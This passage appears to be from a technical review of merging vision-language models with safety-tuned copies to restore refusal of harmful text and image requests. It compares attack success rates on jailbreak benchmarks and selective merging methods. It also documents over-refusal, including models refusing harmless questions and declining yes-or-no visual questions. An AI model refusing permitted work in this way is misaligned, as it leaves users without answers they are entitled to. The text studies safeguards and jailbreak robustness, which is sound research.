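Merging gave the best combination of low attack success and high visual accuracy. It matched sequential training on safety and came within three points of mixed training on visual accuracy. Most of the typed requests that got past mixed training came from WildJailbreak, where 48.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15.8% on SorryBench.

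Preference training fell between the other methods on safety, but it started from a different model. Its text average looks slightly too low, because its results on the two text benchmarks, 4.6% and 25.4%, would average about 23% with the weighting that fits the other rows.

The most important number missing from the paper is the merged model's over-refusal rate. In the paper's examples, the merged model explained how to blow up a balloon and suggested ways to kill time at an airport, while the safety-tuned copy refused both questions. The safety-tuned copy even objected to a picture of a balloon, although the question came without a picture. The merge evidently removed some unnecessary refusals, but two examples can't show how many remain.

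The image average also gives very little weight to SIUO, one of its three benchmarks. SIUO pairs ordinary text with an ordinary picture that together call for caution. In one example, a tired person asks to lie down, and the picture shows railway tracks. The mixed-training model gave harmful answers to 39.5% of SIUO requests, but its reported average across the image benchmarks was 3.1%. A simple mean of the three benchmarks would be 13.3%. Lee and colleagues give no separate SIUO score for the merged model.

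One of the merged model's SIUO answers suggests that it sometimes refuses for the wrong reason. A user wants to take home a discarded plastic bottle, wash it and drink from it. The model refuses and complains about litter, but never warns that the bottle might be contaminated. Llama Guard 3, which judged the answers, checks for harmful content, so it would probably count this answer as safe.

### Did safety training damage vision?

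Sequential training seems to have reduced the model's visual accuracy by a third, but nearly all of the loss comes from one test. SEEDBench, like MMBench, consists of four-option questions about images.

| Model | MMBench | MME | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, no safety training | 65.3% | 61.2% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, mixed training | 66.1% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, sequential training | 60.1% | 2.0% | 64.3% |
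| Tulu-2-VL, no safety training | 66.3% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Tulu-2-VL, preference training | 65.3% | 50.2% | 66.4% |

The drop on MME accounts for 88% of the sequential model's total loss. Without MME, its average falls only from 66.2% to 62.2%.

The sequential model scored 2.0% on MME, where guessing yes or no earns about 50%. An inability to see the images can't alone explain so low a score. The model must have been writing something other than yes or no, most likely refusals. When asked how a landscape in a photograph might have formed, it said only that it could not assist with the request. It may also have answered some questions in a form that the scoring didn't recognise.

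Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten what it learned during visual training. Its scores on the other two tests make that unlikely to be the main cause. Multiple-choice prompts that ask for a letter may be less likely to trigger refusals because they look less like the requests in VLGuard. A model that refuses to say whether there is a dog in a photograph is no more useful to the person asking than one that has forgotten how to tell, but if the problem is refusal, developers may be able to fix it with better safety data, without merging.

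The paper doesn't break down the merged model's 61.6% visual average, but the three scores must add up to about 185. If the MMBench and SEEDBench scores lay between those of the sequential model and its parent, the MME score was between 52% and 60%. So most of the apparent recovery in vision was probably the model giving yes-or-no answers again. At the lower end of that range, those answers would be hardly better than guesses. Preference training may have had the same effect on Tulu-2-VL, whose MME score fell to 50.2% while its other two scores barely moved.

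Differences of about a point in visual accuracy mean little here, because some of the published averages don't match the individual scores. For example, the individual scores for another version of Tulu-2-VL average 64.9%, but the paper reports 63.4%.

### A weaker result with Vicuna

To check that the merge was not specific to Llama-2-Chat, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B as the original chat model.

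| Vicuna vision-language model | Text attack success | Image attack success | Harmless questions refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Conversation-tuned copy | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9% |
| Safety-tuned copy | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| The two copies merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |
| Mixed training | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
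| Preference training on SPA-VL | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

The merged model was as safe as the safety-tuned copy, but it refused only 31.1% of harmless questions, compared with 92.8% for the copy. Its refusal rate was about six points higher than that of the model without safety training. At least in this case, the low attack success rate didn't come from refusing everything.

The merged model's visual accuracy was 12.5 points below the conversation-tuned copy's, although the paper calls this merge balanced. Merging closed 43% of the gap in visual accuracy between the safety-tuned and conversation-tuned copies, compared with 87% in the Llama-2-Chat experiment. It closed 91% of the gap in over-refusal. That gap was measured on XSTest, which contains only text, so the merged model could still be refusing many harmless questions about images.

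The paper gives no scores for the individual visual tests in this experiment. An average loss of 12.5 points could mean that the model lost 12.5 points on every test, which would be serious damage to its vision, or that MME alone fell by 37.5 points. If MME started near 61%, as in the Llama-2-Chat experiment, a 37.5-point fall would leave it well below the 50% expected from guessing, which would again suggest refusals or badly formatted answers. A drop in MME alone seems more likely, because the safety-tuned copy's average fell by about as much as in the first experiment, where MME was the main cause.

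Lee and colleagues don't say what anchor share they used for Vicuna. If they kept 0.4, a smaller share might have preserved more visual accuracy but made the model somewhat less safe.

### What a combined score leaves out

To choose the anchor share, Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. Attack success fell and visual accuracy worsened as the share rose. They picked 0.4 because it gave the highest combined score:

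score = ½ [100 − ½ (text attack success + image attack success) + visual accuracy]

Applying this formula to two of the Llama-2-Chat models without merging gives:

- Sequential training: ½ [100 − ½ (0.67 + 0.68) + 42.3] = 70.8
- Mixed training: ½ [100 − ½ (44.8 + 3.1) + 64.1] = 70.1

The two models have almost equal combined scores but different faults. The first refuses nearly three quarters of harmless questions and almost never gives a usable answer on MME. The second gives harmful answers to almost half of the harmful text requests. A developer could not choose sensibly between them from those scores.

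The formula for the combined score doesn't include over-refusal. A model that refused every question would have an attack success rate and a visual accuracy of 0%, for a combined score of 50. LLaMA-2-Chat-VL without safety training answers most visual questions correctly but scores only 44.5.

The formula also favours safety more than its equal weights suggest. Random guessing would give an average visual accuracy of about 33%, only 31 points below the 64.3% of the model without safety training. That model's average attack success rate is 75.3%, which leaves much more room for improvement. The merged Vicuna model's combined score of 74.2 is the highest of any Vicuna model in the paper, even though every other one except the safety-tuned copy has higher visual accuracy.

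The researchers also chose the anchor share using the same benchmarks on which they reported results. This probably inflated the figures only slightly, since they had only nine values to choose from. The score they used to make the choice is a bigger problem. A developer could instead set a minimum for visual accuracy and a maximum for over-refusal, then take the safest merge that meets both.

### Other merging methods and partners

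TIES and DARE both did slightly worse than plain averaging in the Llama-2-Chat experiment, even though they should be more useful here than in a merge with the original chat model, since there are two task vectors to combine.

| Models merged | Text attack success | Image attack success | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned and conversation-tuned copies, plain average | 0.31% | 0.72% | 61.6% |
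| The same copies, TIES | 0.37% | 1.76% | 60.7% |
| The same copies, DARE | 0.93% | 1.37% | 61.1% |
| Safety-tuned copy and Tulu-2-VL | 1.22% | 1.79% | 61.6% |
| The plain average above and Tulu-2-VL | 1.09% | 0.98% | 63.2% |

Plain averaging is the sensible default because the differences are small and it is simpler. TIES would probably have done better if the two copies' changes had conflicted badly.

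The merges with Tulu-2-VL are more surprising. Without safety training, that model gives harmful answers to 95.4% of image requests, yet both merges kept the rate below 2%. Tulu-2-VL also comes from a different chat model, so the partners don't need to be copies of the same vision-language model. In these merges, though, both partners had the same architecture and descended from Llama 2.

In the last merge, the safety-tuned copy's share must have been below 0.4, because the plain average already contained only 40% of its weights. Attack success still stayed around 1%, so a smaller share may be enough in some cases. This merge also had the highest visual accuracy in the table.

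Refusal seems to have dominated these merges. Choudhary and colleagues saw something similar after merging a refusing text model with one that graded harm. But refusal doesn't always survive averaging so well. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two text models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the pretrained versions they were trained from. As the share of pretrained weights rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell towards the pretrained models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal directly, but the result suggests caution about choosing a pretrained text model as a partner, which a developer might do by mistake with a model such as Qwen2.5-VL.

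### Is the image safety data worth collecting?

Merging with the original chat model needs no safety data, but Lee and colleagues needed the VLGuard safety dataset to make the safety-tuned model they merged with. A fair comparison would therefore set their method against the best use of VLGuard without merging.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a small dataset with 2,000 training images, 977 of them harmful. Each harmful image has one question with a refusal. Each of the other 1,023 has two questions, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. GPT-4 wrote the question-and-answer pairs, about 3,000 in total.

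The dataset's creators had already found that training on VLGuard alone causes over-refusal, and that adding harmless examples prevents most of it. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a vision-language model built on Vicuna:

| Added training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Attack success on harmful XSTest questions | Average visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
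| VLGuard only | 41.6% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data | 80.8% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only instructions | 81.1% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

None of these versions lost visual accuracy, not even the one trained on VLGuard alone. This supports the view that the sequential model in the Llama-2-Chat experiment had not forgotten how to use images. The version with LLaVA examples also reduced the attack success rate on FigStep from 90.4% to 0%. Training it took less than an hour on two A100 processors.

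Lee and colleagues compared their merge with training on VLGuard alone, not with the better version that adds harmless examples, so merging may look more useful than it is. The two papers used different tests, so it is hard to say which approach is better. Training with harmless examples kept visual ability intact, but the share of harmless questions the model answered fell by about ten points. The Vicuna merge increased refusals of harmless questions by only about six points but lowered visual accuracy by 11.7 points compared with the model before any further training.

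Merging may work better on disguised text requests. After training with VLGuard and LLaVA examples, LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers to 13.1% of AdvBench requests when a phrase designed to get past refusal was added. The merged Llama-2-Chat model's rate was 0.31% on a text average that mostly reflects WildJailbreak. The attacks and models differ, however, and neither team tested the other's method.

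A low attack success rate can also be misleading for any model trained on this kind of data. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that refusals learned from VLGuard depend partly on superficial wording, which makes them easy to evade and also makes the model refuse harmless questions. Nobody has tested whether a merged model keeps this weakness.

Merging doesn't clearly save computing time. Fine-tuning on VLGuard took Lee and colleagues about an hour on four H100 processors, compared with 18 hours for preference training. Each round of visual tests took about 90 minutes on four A100s, so testing nine anchor shares would take about 13.5 hours. The conversation-tuned partner also needs its own training run. Merging takes much less computing if somebody has already published a safety-tuned copy of the same model.

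Text-only safety data doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute in training, though it would be easier to collect. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* also trained LLaVA-1.5 on a text safety dataset, with the same 5,000 harmless examples. Attack success fell from 6.5% to 0% on AdvBench's plain requests, but only from 90.4% to 87.0% on FigStep.

Image safety data may still be unnecessary. D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, can be extracted from text alone and still works on image requests in several models. Strengthening it as the model runs increases refusal without retraining. But images can push the model's activity along this direction whether or not they are harmful, so the method can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

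Where image safety data is needed, it may not have to cover every kind of harm. In the VLGuard experiments, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on 500 safety images with no privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related images in the test. A developer might therefore get a usable anchor from a fairly small, incomplete dataset.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this merge on newer models, and Lee and colleagues warn that merging may work less well when the partners' training differs more. They tested the safety of three later vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT 8B, Phi-3-Vision-Instruct and MiniCPM-V-2.6, without merging them. These models gave harmful answers to 55.8% to 85.5% of text requests and more than 90% of image requests.

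In the closest recent work on merging, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged vision-language models to combine ordinary accuracy with robustness to adversarial attacks, not to restore refusal. They found that simple merging traded one for the other almost linearly. The Llama-2-Chat merge did far better than that on refusal, keeping all of the anchor's safety with only 40% of its weights, but other pairs of models may not do the same.

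Suitable anchors for newer models are easy enough to make. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard after their normal training, since the original training data was not available, but it did not merge the resulting models.

Qwen2-VL-7B would be a particularly informative test because its weights are unusually far from its original chat model's, which makes averaging the two risky. A copy of Qwen2-VL-7B fine-tuned briefly on VLGuard should be much closer. Merging Qwen2-VL-7B with each partner separately, at several anchor shares, would provide the missing direct comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B already refuses typed requests about as well as its chat model does, so the useful measurements would be image refusal, over-refusal and visual accuracy.

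## Does merging only some layers or neurons work better?

Plain interpolation blends the chat model's weights into the whole backbone in the same proportion, so it weakens visual training throughout. If refusal and visual skill depend on partly different weights, a selective merge could restore refusal while preserving visual skill. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing which weights to merge. SafeMERGE has the best safety results, all of them from text models. Most studies of selective merging on models that use images measured general ability instead of refusal.

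### Do refusal and visual skill depend on different weights?

Some evidence from vision-language models is encouraging for merging only some neurons. Li and colleagues searched their ten models for individual neurons that cause refusal of typed requests, and found between 48 and 130 in each, about 0.01% of the total. When they held these neurons at their average activity on harmless requests, refusal of harmful typed requests fell by 9 to 33 percentage points, while the models' ability to predict ordinary text mostly changed little. They found no comparable group of neurons for harmful images. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports similar specialisation in a Qwen model. Switching off its safety neurons badly weakened safety, but hurt general ability about as little as switching off random neurons in the same layers.

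A neuron's activity depends on the weights in all the earlier layers as well as its own, so restoring only its own weights in a merge might not make it respond to harmful requests again.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a less hopeful result from the weights of five text models in the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Confining the new changes to those directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than confining them to random directions did. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful answers, removing those directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill by similar amounts. No single layer separated harmfulness from mathematical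 skill either. The tests covered only linear directions, and they used mathematics rather than vision, but they make it seem unlikely that refusal can be cleanly separated from other skills.

### Neuron-Fusion keeps the neurons that changed most

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, assume that visual skill sits mainly in the neurons that changed most during visual training, and that small changes spread across the other neurons add up to the damage in language. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, protects the first group and suppresses changes in the rest. A neuron here means one unit in a layer together with its row or column in each weight matrix. The method has three steps:

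1. Locate: give each neuron i a score, C(i) = Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|, the total size of the changes to its weights, and select the neurons with the highest scores.
2. Suppress: shrink or delete most of the changes in each matrix, for example by keeping only the largest 20%.
3. Restore: for the selected neurons, either put back all the original changes or enlarge the surviving ones until their total size equals C(i) again.

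The remaining changes are then added to the text model's weights. The anchor share is 0 for a fully restored neuron and 1 for a weight whose change was deleted.

Yu and Ananiadou merged two vision-language models, built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, with those text models. They used 13 benchmarks, seven for language and six for vision. These are the average scores:

| Backbone | Llama-3, language | Llama-3, vision | Mistral, language | Mistral, vision |
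|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, unmerged | 57.1% | 64.8% | 55.4% | 63.1% |
| Text model alone | 62.9% | 48.6% | 56.9% | 32.5% |
| Plain interpolation | 61.4% | 63.9% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| TIES | 62.4% | 62.2% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| DARE | 56.9% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 63.1% |
| Best version of Neuron-Fusion | 61.9% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 62.7% |

Neuron-Fusion and plain interpolation both recovered most of the language performance that the Llama-3 model had lost. The best version of Neuron-Fusion beat the best existing method by 0.25 points on Llama-3 and 0.19 on Mistral, averaged over language and vision. Every benchmark score is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 questions per test, so differences this small could easily be chance. Three of the five versions of Neuron-Fusion scored below plain interpolation on each model. DARE left the averages almost unchanged, as expected.

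Some individual benchmark scores also changed more than the averages. For the Llama-3 model, the best version raised GSM8K from 55.2% to 67.6% but lowered GQA from 66.0% to 58.2%.

A further experiment gives the assumption some support. Yu and Ananiadou started from a heavily trimmed merge and restored increasing numbers of the neurons that had changed most. Visual scores rose sharply until about 30% of the neurons had been restored, then began to fall, while language scores declined gradually throughout. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered or only the number.

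The Neuron-Fusion experiments did not measure refusal of harmful requests, but one example is relevant. A merged model with the text model as its backbone scored 0% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Some of its wrong answers were statements that it couldn't see the image or couldn't answer. Of the answers that became correct after the suppression step, 56.7% had previously been such statements. The text model's weights evidently brought back the tendency to decline to answer, and Neuron-Fusion helped remove it. That is useful for science questions, but a developer who tunes the method only for visual accuracy might also remove wanted refusals.

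### Are the largest changes the skill or the damage?

The trimmed merge that Ratzlaff and colleagues used rests on the opposite assumption, that the largest changes are the damage to language.

The four invented weights from the earlier example show the conflict. Suppose weights 1 and 3 belong to one neuron and weights 2 and 4 to another. The first neuron has a change score of 0.14 and the second 0.03, so Neuron-Fusion protects the first. If it suppresses small changes completely, it resets the second.

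| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Vision-language model | 0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues' rule, λ = 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.21 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Neuron-Fusion | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Each rule changes exactly the weights that the other leaves unchanged. In a real model the split would be less exact, because Neuron-Fusion ranks whole neurons while Ratzlaff and colleagues rank individual weights.

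Yet both teams recovered language skills without losing much vision, and both used a vision-language model built on Mistral 7B. Neither tried the other's rule. Since plain interpolation did about as well as Neuron-Fusion, the simplest explanation is that moving weights modestly towards the text model helps, whichever weights are moved. If so, the success of either rule is weak evidence for the assumption behind it.

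Whether merging only some layers or neurons restores refusal better is an open question. Visual training might erase refusals through a few large changes, which Neuron-Fusion would preserve, or through many small ones, which the trimmed merge would preserve. Researchers could help settle this by applying both rules to the same model, at strengths that reduce visual accuracy by the same amount, and counting refusals.

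### SafeMERGE chooses layers by direction

Size may be the wrong thing to look at. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, instead check whether each layer's change points in a direction associated with safety training. They worked only with text models, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on mathematics or medical questions. Their anchor was a copy of the same chat model that they had trained further on up to 2,500 safety examples. For each adapted matrix, the test goes as follows:

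1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a matrix that emphasises the directions in which alignment changed the weights most: C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.
3. Apply it to the fine-tuning change ΔW and measure how far the result still points the same way: ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).
4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, merge that matrix with the anchor's: ΔW_merged = (1 − λ)ΔW + λΔW_safe. Otherwise leave it alone.

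The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with an anchor share of 0.2 for the Llama models and 0.3 for Qwen-2. The method was not very selective at these settings, merging 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

The table shows results for the models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The attack success rates are for DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. "Full merge" means merging every layer with the ordinary chat model, following Farn and colleagues.

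| Text model | Attack success, chat model | Fine-tuned | Full merge | SafeMERGE | GSM8K, fine-tuned | Full merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 78.4% |

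SafeMERGE was safer than the full merge and more accurate in all four cases. On the medical task, it reduced attack success to between 8.1% and 11.1% and kept accuracy within a point of the fine-tuned models'.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing layers, because the two merges used different anchors. Three of the four SafeMERGE models were safer than the chat models they came from, so the extra safety training must have contributed. A better test raised the threshold until SafeMERGE merged every layer with the same safety-tuned anchor. As it merged more layers, safety kept improving but task accuracy fell. Merging as few as eight matrices already reduced harmful answers substantially. Merging only some layers therefore seems to preserve more task accuracy but give up some safety.

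The test cannot distinguish a change that exactly undoes safety training from one that repeats it. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, so ρ stays the same and the test could pass both changes. Djuhera and colleagues describe low scores as a sign that a layer has turned away from the safety direction or against it, but the formula can detect only turning away. V also contains everything else that the chat model learned after pretraining, which is the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues warn about. A comparison with merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would show how much the test contributes.

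Djuhera and colleagues compared it with choosing layers by the size of their change. For Llama-3.1, the size-based rule left attack success at 17.4%, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1%. Qwen-2 showed the same pattern. This is evidence against using the size of a layer's change as a guide to lost safety, but the accuracy figure is suspiciously low. The original chat model scored 73.8% and the fine-tuned one 78.2%, so mildly averaging such closely related models should not have lowered accuracy to 42.1%, whichever layers were merged. Something else may have differed between the merges.

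The safety tests used direct requests without jailbreaks. The results may also not carry over to vision-language models, because the LoRA training changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, whereas visual training usually changes the whole backbone. In every matrix that failed SafeMERGE's test, the merge would shrink the visual changes by the anchor share, just as plain interpolation does.

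### A separate anchor share for each component

A single layer can contain some changes worth keeping and others worth undoing. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, tried to separate them in models that control robots. Developers make these models by training a vision-language model on robot demonstrations. The resulting model can move a robot arm but can barely describe a picture. The researchers used the vision-language model PaliGemma-3B as the anchor to repair π0-FAST and π0.5, two models built from it.

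Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes the task vector of each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a pattern, and the vectors u and v give its shape. The merged matrix keeps a fraction aₖ of each one:

θ = θ_anchor + a₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + a₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The anchor share of component k is therefore 1 − aₖ. Aissi and colleagues used gradient descent to learn roughly 380,000 of these fractions from 5,000 examples of robot actions and 5,000 image captions. They kept the original weights frozen, and training took about three hours on one H100 processor. This takes little compute, but unlike the other merges it needs data and a training run.

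In the table, VQAv2 tests answers to questions about photographs, and robot success is a plain average over three sets of simulated tasks.

| Model | VQAv2 | Robot success |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B (anchor) | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0-FAST, unmerged | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST, plain interpolation, λ = 0.1 | 9.0% | 11.7% |
| π0-FAST, plain interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST, learned share for each component | 28.9% | 71.4% |
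| π0.5, unmerged | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5, learned share for each layer | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| π0.5, learned share for each component | 48.7% | 90.2% |

This is the clearest case in which finer selection worked better. With the same training objective, one learned share per layer ruined robot control, while one per component kept nearly all of it and recovered most of the visual question answering. But robot training is an extreme case, because it had moved the weights so far that an anchor share of only 0.1 destroyed most of the skill. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral lost much less at that share.

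The learned fractions also bear on the dispute about large changes. In π0.5, the average fraction was zero for the 200 largest components and rose to about 0.8 for much smaller ones. Restoring language meant undoing the largest components, while robot control depended on many small ones. This fits the assumption of Ratzlaff and colleagues, but it is also compatible with that of Yu and Ananiadou, because a large component can consist of tiny changes spread over a whole matrix, the kind of change they blame for the damage.

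Aissi and colleagues measured captions, question answering and robot control. Their method restores ability, and nobody knows whether it would restore refusal.

### Which rules have been tested on refusal?

| Selection rule | Models merged | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Move the largest changes (Ratzlaff and colleagues) | Three LLaVA models with their text models | None |
| Keep the neurons that changed most (Neuron-Fusion) | Two vision-language models with their text models | None |
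| Merge only attention weights (Wang and colleagues) | Five vision-language models with text models | None |
| Merge layers that fail a direction test (SafeMERGE) | Four fine-tuned text models with safety-tuned copies | Typed requests |
| Learn a share for each component (Aissi and colleagues) | Two robot-control models with PaliGemma-3B | None |
| Search for strengths layer by layer (Zhao and colleagues) | Medical vision-language models with a safety vector | Typed and image requests |

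Only the layer-by-layer search has safety results for models that use images. It adjusts a safety vector in every layer instead of picking some layers to merge.

Plain interpolation is still the sensible method to try first, since the training-free rules have barely beaten it, even on general ability. If it weakens the model's vision too much, the component method looks like the most promising one to adapt. A developer could replace the robot examples with questions about images, and the captions with harmful requests that the chat model refuses. The training data would also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the learned fractions might make the model refuse harmless requests too.

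## Why can text refusals return while image refusals do not?

When Zhao and colleagues merged the medical model Lingshu with a safer model, refusals of typed requests rose, but refusals of similar requests written inside images barely changed. There are two competing explanations for such a gap. One is that the original chat model never learned to refuse when the harm is in an image, so merging it in cannot restore such refusals. The other is that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present, but harmful images mostly don't trigger it.

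For harm that a user could also put into words, the evidence favours the trigger explanation. This gives little more reason to expect that merging with a text-only chat model will restore image refusals, because merging changes the refusal mechanism more directly than it changes what reaches that mechanism. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed a model's training or internal activity, so applying it to merging requires some inference.

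### Keeping the chat model's middle layers

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles a selective merge. While training Llama-2-Chat 7B to handle images, they froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier research on text models had linked to recognising and refusing malicious requests. Those nine layers kept the chat model's exact weights, as they would in a merge with an anchor share of 1 for those layers and 0 for the rest. The main difference is that the other layers could adjust to the frozen ones during training, which a merge doesn't allow.

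They also tried freezing earlier and later layers:

| Frozen layers | Visual accuracy | Harmless questions refused | Image attack success | Text attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 25.1% | 97.3% | 58.6% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.1% | 21.3% | 98.4% | 65.3% |
| 6 to 14 | 65.2% | 27.4% | 91.5% | 41.3% |
| 15 to 31 | 48.3% | 26.1% | 97.9% | 61.6% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered attack success by 17.3 percentage points for text and 5.8 for images, without reducing visual accuracy. Freezing layers 15 to 31, nearly twice as many, didn't help. With Vicuna 7B as the chat model, freezing the middle layers lowered text attack success from 58.7% to 47.6% and image attack success from 97.3% to 93.7%.

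The top row of the table may contain a mistake. Its three safety figures are almost identical to those for the Vicuna model, while the fully trained Llama model in the main experiment had attack success rates of 54.4% and 96.2%. Compared with those rates, the improvements are smaller, at 13.1 points for text and 4.7 for images, but text still improves more than images.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the safety knowledge in the original chat model mostly concerns text. This fits the missing-training explanation, but the small improvement on images doesn't. If the chat model had learned nothing that applied to images, keeping its layers should have made no difference to image requests, but the share that got no harmful answer more than tripled, from 2.7% to 8.5%. The equivalent share for text rose by less than half, from 41.4% to 58.7%. Some of the gain on images could be chance, since training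 runs vary.

Similarly, text-only safety training seems to have helped Tulu-2-VL most with the images that are most like text. It lowered the attack success rate from 94.8% to 87.6% on FigStep's written requests and from 96.0% to 91.7% on MM-SafetyBench, but left it at 91.0% on SIUO's ordinary pictures.

### Changed hidden states don't show why refusals disappear

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of damage inside the model. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. At intervals during adaptation, the researchers gave harmful text questions to the original chat model and the partly adapted one, then measured the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the last position. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

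The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It also fell as training went on. Lee and colleagues suggest that adaptation disrupts the layers responsible for safety.

This comparison alone shows only a correlation. Small differences can build up from layer to layer in any fine-tuned model, and layers 6 to 14 were not the ones that had changed most. The last position also carries information about the coming answer, so the hidden states would differ whenever one model was about to refuse and the other to comply, whatever the reason. Running the same comparison with harmless questions would help show whether the change was specific to harm.

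The freezing experiment is stronger evidence than the hidden-state comparison, because the researchers changed how particular layers were trained and then measured the effect on safety. The hidden-state comparison also can't explain the failure on images, since it used only text questions.

### Models that kept their text refusals

Some vision-language models never lost their text refusals, so their responses to images suggest what would happen if a merge restored every lost text refusal. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared three such models with the text chat models they were built from. They collected 20,531 images of things such as weapons, alcohol, gore and pornography, and had an AI model write a caption for each. They then asked the models to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption,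 and counted how often the models avoided a toxic response.

| Vision-language model | Subject | Chat model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Guns | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Pornography | 27.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Guns | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Pornography | 73.0% | 70.6% | 4.2% |

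The two models handled captions almost exactly as their chat models did, but almost never refused the images. Merging could therefore hardly improve their text refusals. This suggests that a merge might fully restore text refusals and still leave image refusals near zero.

The gap between refusal rates on captions and images is more informative than the absolute rates, which are hard to interpret. Describing a picture of a beer isn't harmful, so Qwen-VL-Chat's 83.3% refusal rate on captions about alcohol looks more like over-refusal than safety.

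Xu, Pang and colleagues then tried to close that gap without teaching the model to refuse harmful images. They trained a new vision-language model from Mistral 7B and added a term to the loss that pulled the hidden states of each image towards those of its caption. The new model avoided a toxic response for 30.8% of the gun images and 20.7% of the pornographic ones. Across all seven subjects, its rate of avoiding toxic responses to images was between 53% and 77% of the text chat model's rate for captions.

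This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the missing-training explanation. But the model also received a retrieved text related to each image, from a collection that included 5,000 toxic texts, so it may sometimes have been refusing the text rather than the image. Without the retrieved text, the model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, but by a smaller margin.

A merge can't be expected to bring an image's hidden states closer to those of a matching caption, because it copies the projector unchanged and nothing in the averaging formula aligns the two.

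### Moving image inputs back towards text

The trigger explanation treats refusal as a threshold. In its simplest form, the model refuses when

h · d > τ

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, d is a direction associated with refusal, and τ is the threshold. The dot product of h and d measures how far h lies along d. Researchers can estimate d by taking the average hidden state for requests the model refuses and subtracting the average for requests it accepts.

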